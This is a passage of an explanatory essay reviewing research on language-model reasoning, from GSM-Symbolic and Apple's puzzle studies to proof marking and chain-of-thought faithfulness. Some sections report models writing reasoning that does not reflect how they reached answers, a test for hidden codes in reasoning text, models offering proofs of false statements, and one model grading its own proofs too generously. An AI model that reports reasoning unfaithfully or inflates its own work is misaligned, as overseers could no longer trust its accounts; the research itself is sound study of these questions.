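Desi Ivanova and two co-authors replied in detail in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). They first objected that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance. If a model has an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score will usually fall between about 78 and 92. Mirzadeh and colleagues had called it noteworthy that models' scores varied so much between their 50 sets, but the variation was no larger than this calculation predicts.

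The new questions may also have been harder. The Apple paper prints only one template in full. The original problem is about 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it could never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in additions of different lengths, then estimated the effect of the larger numbers. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the problem right 86.6 per cent of the time with smaller, more realistic numbers, and 82.1 per cent of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than a point. This is an extrapolation from a single template, but it shows how a model could set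 up every problem correctly and still score lower.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, accepting that their results are not statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions but rejecting those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will answer it correctly every time, not 85 per cent of the time. A pupil who has mastered primary school problems but not secondary school ones would score 50 per cent on an even mixture, but would get the same questions right every time. Similarly, a model that solves a problem about Sophie should still solve it when only the name is changed to Anna, which Gemma2-9b often failed to do.

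This is their best argument, because larger numbers can't explain a failure when only the name has changed. They set most of the models to always choose the most probable text, so bad luck in the sampling can't explain it either. But the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one in their paper. It shows that changing a name can make some small models give a wrong answer instead of a right one, not that models in general did worse on new questions. The comparison with a pupil also rests on what they expect of pupils, since they didn't test any.

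In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the original models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new questions. The new questions also had larger numbers overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. When the analysis accounted for this, only 4 models did significantly worse.

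The other models may also have had a small drop, because 100 original questions are too few to detect one. If none of the models had really got worse, about 1 in 20 would still have crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, so 8 is more than one would expect. But the models all faced the same questions, so a quirk in those questions could have affected several of them.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the 8 models had failed. Phi-2's performance still dropped when the examples used different wording, but not when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so its trouble seems to be with calculation. A small Gemma model recovered when the examples listed all the quantities under a heading before solving the problem, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each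 number referred to. Llama3-8B often gave no answer in the new formats. Only two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, seemed to be relying purely on patterns from their training data.

Whether arithmetic errors should count as failures of reasoning depends on the rule being tested, although Długosz and colleagues hold that they should not. A multiplication error is irrelevant to the claim that a model can turn a story into the right series of operations, but it is evidence against the claim that the model applies the rules of arithmetic exactly.

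### Irrelevant or merely ambiguous

The drops in the last column of the GSM-Symbolic table are much too big to be noise. But a sentence the tester considers irrelevant may seem relevant to the person answering. People don't usually mention facts for no reason, and readers of school problems have learned to expect that they will need every number.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this explanation. Apple hadn't released its GSM-NoOp questions, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from early 2026, add a distracting statement to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. They discarded the malformed ones, which left 945. They then had GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judge whether each added statement was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. GPT-5.5 accepted "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", for example, but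 rejected a statement that gave a second price for an item, from a sale the month before.

On all 945 questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions the first judge kept, it fell by between 0 and 2 points for each of the three models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with a second judge, which kept 36 per cent of the questions rather than 12 per cent.

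The post's rerun used the same version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper appeared. That version lost over 30 points in 2024 but almost nothing on the filtered questions in 2026. Since the model was the same, the difference must lie in the questions. The data therefore don't support the post's conclusion that Apple's findings held for the models of 2024 but no longer describe the leading ones.

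Filtering may have made the test too easy, though. A statement about last month's price is distracting because it resembles something useful, but a careful reader who knows that the question is about today's price would ignore it. Removing such statements may have defeated most of the test's purpose. Some of Apple's published examples are also hard to excuse as ambiguous. One asks what Liam should pay "now" and mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and o1-preview took 10 per cent off the bill. Giving the same questions to people would settle this. If most of them also take off the 10 per cent, the question is flawed. On current evidence, leading models ignore statements that clearly don't matter, but it is unclear how they compare with people on statements that might.

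### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules instead. They chose 11 tasks that language models did well on and made a version of each that required the same kind of reasoning under a less common convention. In one, the models had to follow programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, they had to judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions.

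The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine. To add 27 and 35, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, then writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, but someone who slips back into base 10 will write 62.

A model might fail this task because it didn't understand the instruction. Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, which asked for the next number in the given base (in base 9, 30 comes after 28). GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, passed the check 90 per cent of the time. When prompted to think step by step, it added correctly 98 per cent of the time in base 10 but only 39 per cent of the time in base 9.

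The results for other bases suggest that GPT-4's accuracy depended partly on how often people write about a base. Base 8 and base 16 are common in computing, and GPT-4 scored 60 and 74 per cent on them. Base 11 is closer to base 10 but rarer, and GPT-4 scored 57 per cent on it. If GPT-4 had applied one general procedure for addition, with the base as an input, how common a base is should have made little difference.

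But GPT-4 was doing more than reciting. Its scores in unusual bases were far above what guessing would give, and they rose quickly when the prompt included worked examples. With 16 examples, it got 88 per cent of the base-9 sums right. On most of the tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the unusual ones. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

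They also admit that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and that people may do worse under unfamiliar conventions when time is short. They expect people would manage with enough time, but they didn't test this. All four models date from 2023, so the scores are outdated. The design is still useful because anyone can repeat it on a new model with a new convention.

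### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Testers can write only a limited number of variations by hand. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) automates the work by translating a problem into a symbolic form, such as a short program, altering it and translating the result back into words. Running the altered program gives the new answer. The method has three levels, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. In the baker's case, the first level is the original problem. The second changes the problem, for example by adding an eighth tray. The third states the original problem and then asks what would have been left if the baker had sold 10 rolls instead of 5, so the model has to keep some facts and revise others. *RE-IMAGINE* reports notable drops in accuracy on the variations, but a drop on the third level could partly reflect the extra difficulty of keeping track of two versions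 of a story.

Javier González and Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research also drew on Pearl in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), using two of his measures to check whether a model correctly connects a condition to a conclusion logically. The probability of necessity is the chance that the conclusion would have been false without the condition, in cases where both are true. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the conclusion would have been true with the condition, in cases where both are false.

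This example uses the condition "divisible by 3" and the conclusion "divisible by 6" for the whole numbers from 1 to 60. The table shows what should happen when we reverse the condition and keep everything else about the number the same, including whether it is even. The last column gives an imaginary model's answers.

| Numbers | How many | Supposition | Should count as divisible by 6 | Model says divisible by 6 |
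|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, divisible by 3 | 10 | Not divisible by 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Even, not divisible by 3 | 20 | Divisible by 3 | 20 | 12 |
| Odd, not divisible by 3 | 20 | Divisible by 3 | 0 | 8 |

The true probability of necessity is 10 ÷ 10, or 1, because no number can be divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3. The true probability of sufficiency is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, because divisibility by 3 is enough only if the number is even. Neither measure uses the other 10 numbers, which are the odd multiples of 3.

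The imaginary model drops the conclusion for only 6 of the first 10 numbers, so its probability of necessity is 0.6. It may answer every ordinary question about divisibility correctly, but it doesn't consistently treat divisibility by 3 as a requirement. Its probability of sufficiency is (12 + 8) ÷ 40, or 0.5, which is correct only because its 16 wrong answers out of 40 cancelled out. A tester therefore has to check the individual answers as well as the two totals.

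The measures also require a model to suppose impossible things, such as 8 being divisible by 3, and a model that rejects such a supposition may still be reasoning well. The measures work better for conditions that could have been otherwise, such as whether it rained.

González and Nori took the idea further in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with Jacqueline Maasch and others. It proposes scores that combine accuracy on ordinary questions with accuracy on "what if" questions, and ways of training models to do better on both. A model trained on "what if" questions may learn shortcuts for those too, so the tester needs a kind of question that was not part of the training.

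### Right answers from surface rules

A model can also pass a test with a rule that happens to work on every question in it. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, which used visual puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC, each built around a simple concept such as being inside something. The group asked for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer, and compared the models' rules with people's. The reasoning models gave many right answers but often described rules based on what the study calls "surface-level 'shortcuts'", and they identified the intended concept considerably less often than people did.

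Suppose the intended rule is to remove whatever is inside a box, and in every example the object inside is red. The rule "remove the red object" also gives the right answer each time. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell which rule a system used, but the two rules give different answers on a new puzzle with a blue object inside the box and a red one outside.

*A2RBench*, which also asks for the rule behind each answer, makes a similar comparison with more recent models. A separate language model sorts the models' right answers by the quality of the reasoning. If the examples turn 1, 2 into 2, 4 and 3, 4 into 6, 8, a model may reach the right answer for 5, 6 by doubling each number or by flawed logic, which *A2RBench* calls "surface fitting". *A2RBench* also swaps the familiar symbols in symbol puzzles for others, to test how much a model depends on recognising them.

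On a representative subset of the puzzles, the best of 14 models scored 39.8 per cent, and people scored 68.5 per cent. People can reason, yet they failed nearly a third of the puzzles, so a wrong answer on a hard puzzle is weak evidence of a zombie. It is better evidence when a model reaches the right answer by a surface rule, provided that the rule given in its explanation is the one it used.

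## Testing whether a procedure is carried out exactly on longer problems

Someone who can add column by column can add forty-digit numbers as well as four-digit ones, given enough paper, but someone who has only memorised common sums will fail once the numbers get longer. Testers can look for the same difference in a system by making a task longer without changing its rules. A system that applies a general procedure should keep succeeding until it runs out of memory, time or room to write, while one that relies on learned patterns should fail soon after the problems become longer than the ones it learned from.

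Nouha Dziri and colleagues made an earlier form of this argument in *Faith and Fate* (2023), a paper on the limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. One of their tasks was to pick numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two neighbours. From the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4. The same procedure works for a list of any length, but a longer list takes more steps, and a model's chance of completing them all without a mistake shrinks exponentially.

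### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Language models tried to solve four puzzles that can be made longer by adding pieces. The table shows the rough puzzle sizes at which the reasoning models' accuracy fell to almost zero.

| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
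| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space, only moving forwards | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top blocks | By 30 blocks |

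They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning model V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. All of these models are now old. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

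On the easiest puzzles, the models without a reasoning mode matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty, and every model scored zero on the hardest ones. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but then wrote shorter ones as they neared the difficulty at which their accuracy fell to zero, even though they were mostly well below their output limit. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

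Shojaee and colleagues then added an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. This is the paper's most important result for identifying reasoning zombies, because it comes from testing only whether the models apply a rule specified in advance. Like Carroll's Tortoise, the models had the rule in writing but didn't reliably act on it.

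They got the same result with Checker Jumping, but that trial is less convincing. The algorithm they supplied was a search, which tries every possible move and backs up at each dead end. Carrying it out by hand can take far more steps than the 24 in the solution, so the model still had to do most of the hard work.

### Whether the puzzles were fair

The paper drew several replies within weeks. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected that long solutions might not fit in the space allowed. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the limit at about 13 disks, and claimed that the models had failed there. The models actually collapsed at about 8 disks, where the full solution takes some 2,550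 tokens, and their first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit.

The objection to River Crossing is correct. The original paper included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a crossing with *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people is possible only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1, so at most five pairs can cross with a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger puzzles in a revised version. Their conclusion still holds, because most of the models already failed with three pairs.

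Lawsen also claims that models lost marks for correctly recognising that the impossible puzzles had no solution. But when Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing puzzles to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools, it also declared some solvable ones "logically impossible". A model's statement that a puzzle is impossible therefore doesn't show that it recognised the puzzle had no solution.

Lawsen's third objection is that the models could solve the problem but cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admits he ran too few trials to be sure.

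This explains why some lists of moves were incomplete, but not why others had an illegal move near the beginning. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since a model could recall it from what is a standard programming exercise. Even if the model worked it out without recalling it, writing a program is a different task from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues had already put the method in the prompt, so the model didn't need to know it.

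### How small errors add up

A system that has the right procedure but makes occasional errors will also fail on long problems. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of making *n* moves without an error is *p*^*n*. A Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the solution's length. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution at three levels of accuracy per move.

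| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4% |

A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time solves about a third of ten-disk puzzles and practically no fifteen-disk ones. A collapse on long puzzles could therefore come from either a reasoner that occasionally slips or a zombie. Khan and colleagues rightly criticise the Apple paper for not comparing its results with the decline that occasional slips alone would produce.

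A constant rate of slips doesn't fit the results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved almost all of the five-disk puzzles and almost none of the eight-disk ones, and no column in the table drops that quickly. If slips at a constant rate had made it fail 5 per cent of the five-disk puzzles, it should still have solved about 66 per cent of the eight-disk ones. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks, perhaps because it could check its drafts of short solutions but not of long ones.

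Claude's first errors are harder to explain. It averaged more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the 10-disk solution, because the solver has to move the top ten disks out of the way first. A system applying the standard procedure would therefore do the same work up to that point. With 25 attempts at each size, chance would typically shift the average position of the first error by only about a fifth, so a drop of more than half is unlikely to be luck. The two extra disks at the bottom seem to have affected Claude's early moves, even though they were irrelevant to them.

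Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by setting DeepSeek-R1 to always choose the most probable next piece of text. It did slightly worse, collapsing at 8 disks, where it had solved 18 per cent of the puzzles with the usual random sampling. Unlucky choices of text were therefore not the main cause. Errors could still have accumulated, since the most probable next move can also be wrong.

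*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the length of the answer while keeping the puzzle the same size. It tests models on the first few moves of a ten-disk puzzle, then on progressively more moves, and shuffles the disks' labels so that a memorised solution won't help. Accuracy still collapses as the answer gets longer, but it follows the curve that an accumulation of small random errors would produce. This is evidence that the models have a procedure and occasionally slip in carrying it out, rather than lacking one. However, a model that always mishandled certain rare positions could produce a similar curve, because a longer answer is more likely to include one of them.

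### Which errors would point to a zombie

To distinguish a zombie from a reasoner that sometimes slips, testers need to know where each error occurs and what kind it is. A model that slips will usually get the same step right on another try, whereas one with a faulty rule will tend to repeat its mistake. Slips should be about as frequent in a 12-disk puzzle as in a 10-disk one, and should not depend on what the disks are called. A sudden rise in errors just beyond the sizes common in training data would suggest that the model relies on learned patterns.

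Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the difference, and suggest that larger crossings are rare on the web. Lawsen's simpler explanation is that the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to find. A solver can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the remaining turns make the only legal move that uses another disk. River Crossing has no such simple rule, so the solver has to search. The comparison between the two puzzles therefore doesn't show that familiarity was the cause.

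The kind of error can also help explain why a model fails. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and has the model write the new position after every move. The model has misapplied the rule if it has the right position but picks a move that breaks the strategy, and it has lost track of the pieces if it picks the right move but writes the wrong position.

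*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) sorts errors in this way for GPT-2 and T5, two small, old networks trained on such puzzles. When GPT-2 failed at Blocks World puzzles like those it had trained on, it went round in circles 81 per cent of the time and never made an illegal move. On unfamiliar puzzles, 91 per cent of its failures were illegal moves, so its knowledge of which moves are legal apparently did not extend beyond familiar puzzles. T5 mostly went in circles or stopped early on both kinds, and only 4 per cent of its failures on unfamiliar puzzles were illegal moves. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

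### Carrying out a plan over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that failures on long tasks are mistakes in execution that people have misread as an inability to reason. To test execution without requiring planning or other knowledge, they gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "river" is −12, the totals after those two words are 40 and 28.

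All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Their accuracy on each turn also fell as they went on. To test whether this was because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they did worse the more errors the history contained.

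Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it looks less like slipping than they suggest. They marked each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes were irrelevant to the rule. A bookkeeper isn't more likely to forget a carry on Friday because Monday's mistake is still in the ledger. A model that makes more errors after seeing errors seems to be partly continuing a pattern in the text, which here is that of someone who makes arithmetic mistakes.

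Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Reasoning models could also handle many more words in a single turn. The table shows how many numbers each model could add in one turn and still get the total right at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Model (2025) | Numbers added |
|---|---|
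| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies it got about 99.99 per cent of the steps right. The task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while each Hanoi move depends on the one before.

These results are good evidence that reasoning models can apply a simple rule very reliably. But separating planning from execution doesn't show whether a model reasons. Lawrence and Maasch's standard counts a failure to execute the steps as a failure to reason. Even Sinha and colleagues define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning the steps and executing them.

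### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. This is plausible, given how far GPT-5 was ahead of its rivals in 2025, but he gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a rerun of the four puzzles on those models. Kambhampati agrees that newer models can follow steps for longer, though unevenly, but thinks that most of the time they probably still aren't learning the algorithm.

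Two papers test models that are newer than those Apple tested but older than GPT-5.5. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, and still describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the disks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocks World puzzles, and that its chain of thought lengthens in proportion to the complexity of the plan. A system working through a procedure should behave this way. Apple found that effort fell instead, so its finding doesn't hold for every later model.

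A rerun on a current model should go well beyond 8 disks, because a model with a lower error rate still fails, only on larger puzzles. Cutting the error rate per move to a tenth makes solutions about ten times as long feasible, which adds only three or four disks. A new model that solves ten disks might have a better procedure or just make fewer slips, so the tester would still have to look at its errors on longer puzzles.

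### Exactness from the whole system

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI released in 2025, to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Ordinary software split the puzzle into single moves. At each step, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The model never saw the rest of the solution, so it couldn't be misled by its earlier mistakes.

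The software asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was much less reliable when it rambled. If the model is right with probability *p*, and there is only one likely wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first is:

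1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

If a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time and a move needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. The chance of even one wrong move in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1 per cent. Without voting, the same model would have essentially no chance of finishing.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model had a faulty rule, it would give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and the software would accept it. The success of voting is therefore evidence that most errors were slips. In an earlier trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as they added disks. There were exceptions, though, including one move that took 18 rounds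 of voting for no obvious reason.

A system that needs voting to avoid errors can still be exact, if it corrects its errors reliably. Ordinary computers also rely on error correction, since bits in their memory occasionally flip, and we still say that they can add. But the exactness belongs to the whole system, including the correction. In this case, people supplied the strategy, and software split up the task, carried the position from one move to the next and counted the votes. GPT-4.1-mini contributed single moves that were nearly always right. The result shows that the model can apply the rule for one move, but not that it can solve the puzzle by itself.

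The model deserves more credit when it organises the work itself. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini run programs and asked it to get 20 pairs across the river in a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it detected the error by simulating the crossing, switched to another method and found a valid solution. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but ran a faulty plan and didn't detect that the result broke the rules. The programming language executed both plans exactly, so the models differed in how they chose and checked their methods.

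## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Most of the tests so far judge a model by its answers. Judging it by its chain of thought raises three separate questions: whether the steps are correct, whether the chain affected the answer, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. A chain of thought looks like better evidence because it seems to show how the model reached the answer, but it shows this only if it is faithful.

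Suppose someone gives a model the problem about the baker's rolls but accidentally leaves a note in the prompt with the answer, 37, and the model answers 37.

| Chain of thought | How the model got 37 | Correct steps? | Affected the answer? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 6 = 42, and 42 − 5 = 37" | It copied the note, and would have done so without writing anything | Yes | No | No |
| "7 × 6 = 43, and 43 − 5 = 37" | It made up steps to end at the note's number, then copied the last number it had written | No | Yes | No |
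| "The note gives 37, so the baker must have 37 rolls left" | It settled on the note's number before it began to write | No, because the note could be wrong | No | Yes |

A reader can check the steps without knowing anything about the model. A tester has to change the text to find out whether it affected the answer. Faithfulness is the hardest to check, because the tester needs another way to know what produced the answer.

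### Marking the whole proof

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark complete proofs instead. Eleven reasoning models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each, and two judges marked every solution out of 7. Seven of the models scored below 5 per cent, and the best, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 per cent. The leading models were by then matching top human competitors on AIME, which requires only a number as the answer.

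The judges recorded the first serious error in each solution. The most common was flawed logic, such as a step with no justification. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". Models also noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. They made few mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, and nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. One model, QwQ, correctly found that every even number met a problem's conditions, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single final answer in a box.

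Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the marking doesn't explain the whole gap between the two scores. Both scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks: MathArena as an Evaluation Platform for Mathematics with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 Olympiad. A system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86 per cent on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and the competition's official jury marked its proofs. That score would have put it among the top three human entrants. The best models can therefore write proofs that experts accept, which few could do in early 2025.

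Models don't reliably follow the rules of proof when a proof is impossible. In another of MathArena's tests, researchers take a result from a recent mathematics paper, change it so that it is false, and ask a model to prove it. Any proof the model offers must contain an error, so nobody has to read it to know it is invalid. A model passes if it points out that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 38 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5 per cent. GPT-5.4 had scored 95 per cent on the Olympiad. Asking for a proof suggests that the statement is true, and a student might also start by trusting it, but a student who applied the rules exactly would get stuck because no valid proof exists.

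### Producing reasons and judging them

We might expect a model that applies rules of inference when it writes a proof to notice when someone else breaks them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using solutions with the right answer but bad reasoning to school and competition mathematics problems. They made the flaws by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, removing a necessary fact from the question, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine models marked each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless reasoning.

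All nine models solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems and rejected at least 97.4 per cent of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. But when the reasoning was bad and the answer was right, the best model, Claude Fable 5, rejected 83 per cent of solutions, GPT-5 only 52 per cent, and the older o1 only 25 per cent.

Sun and colleagues think the models partly judged the reasoning by whether the answer was right. In many chains of thought, the models solved the problem themselves, got the same answer and then approved the solution. Experiments on the internal activity of smaller models support this explanation.

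In one example, the problem is to find how many trucks Jeff has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted that the answer was 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation that it didn't contain. The score is somewhat defensible, because the solution did mention that 20 and its double make 60, which is enough to confirm the answer. Full marks for solutions with deleted steps are also debatable, since mathematicians often leave steps out, although the instructions were to mark such gaps as flaws. Full marks are harder to excuse for a solution whose steps are in random order.

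For comparison, 195 people solved 81 per cent of a set of school problems and rejected 75 per cent of the solutions with bad reasoning and right answers. Their drop was much smaller than that of most models, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models' problems included harder ones, on which the models did worse. People also rejected 17 per cent of the flawless solutions, so they may have caught more flaws partly because they marked more harshly. They did little better than chance when a step was missing.

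Models can be good markers in other settings. MathArena compared automatic marks for the 2026 Olympiad with the marks after human review. GPT-5.4's marks were almost identical to the reviewed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gave higher marks, especially to its own proofs, which it scored at 59 per cent when the reviewed mark was 47. Someone who uses one model to check another's reasoning should therefore first test the checker on bad arguments that reach right answers.

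### Changing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer would change. They used a now very old Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives the same answer without the text, the text probably didn't produce that answer.

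The table shows the results for four of the eight sets. The score for dependence on the text is 0 if cutting the text never changes the answer. It rises when cuts change the answer more often and when cuts later in the text still change it.

| Questions | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text | Dependence on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
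| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer on more than 60 per cent of the algebra questions but on fewer than 10 per cent of the school science questions. A model that can already answer a science question has little use for the text, so a low percentage doesn't mean that it can't reason. On the logic questions, the model's answers depended quite heavily on the text, but accuracy rose by only one point, so the text can affect answers without improving them much.

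In another test, Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30 per cent of a population owned a television, and that 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population had at least four. After the experimenters changed 24 to 20 in its chain of thought, it calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67 per cent instead. The text clearly affected that answer. When a planted mistake doesn't change the answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or read it and corrected the mistake.

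Lanham and colleagues also replaced the text with rows of dots, to check whether the reasoning helped only by giving the model more time to compute before it answered. The dots didn't help, and on some questions they slightly lowered accuracy. Yet Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. The two results are compatible, because a model may have to learn to use dots. Lanham and colleagues suggest that their model did worse with long rows of dots because it had seen nothing like them in training.

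A third possibility was that the exact wording contained a code that people couldn't read. Paraphrasing the chain of thought would have scrambled such a code, but the model did about as well with the paraphrase.

Newer models write much longer chains of thought, and many of the steps may be unnecessary. According to Quanta, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2025 that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered the models' scores.

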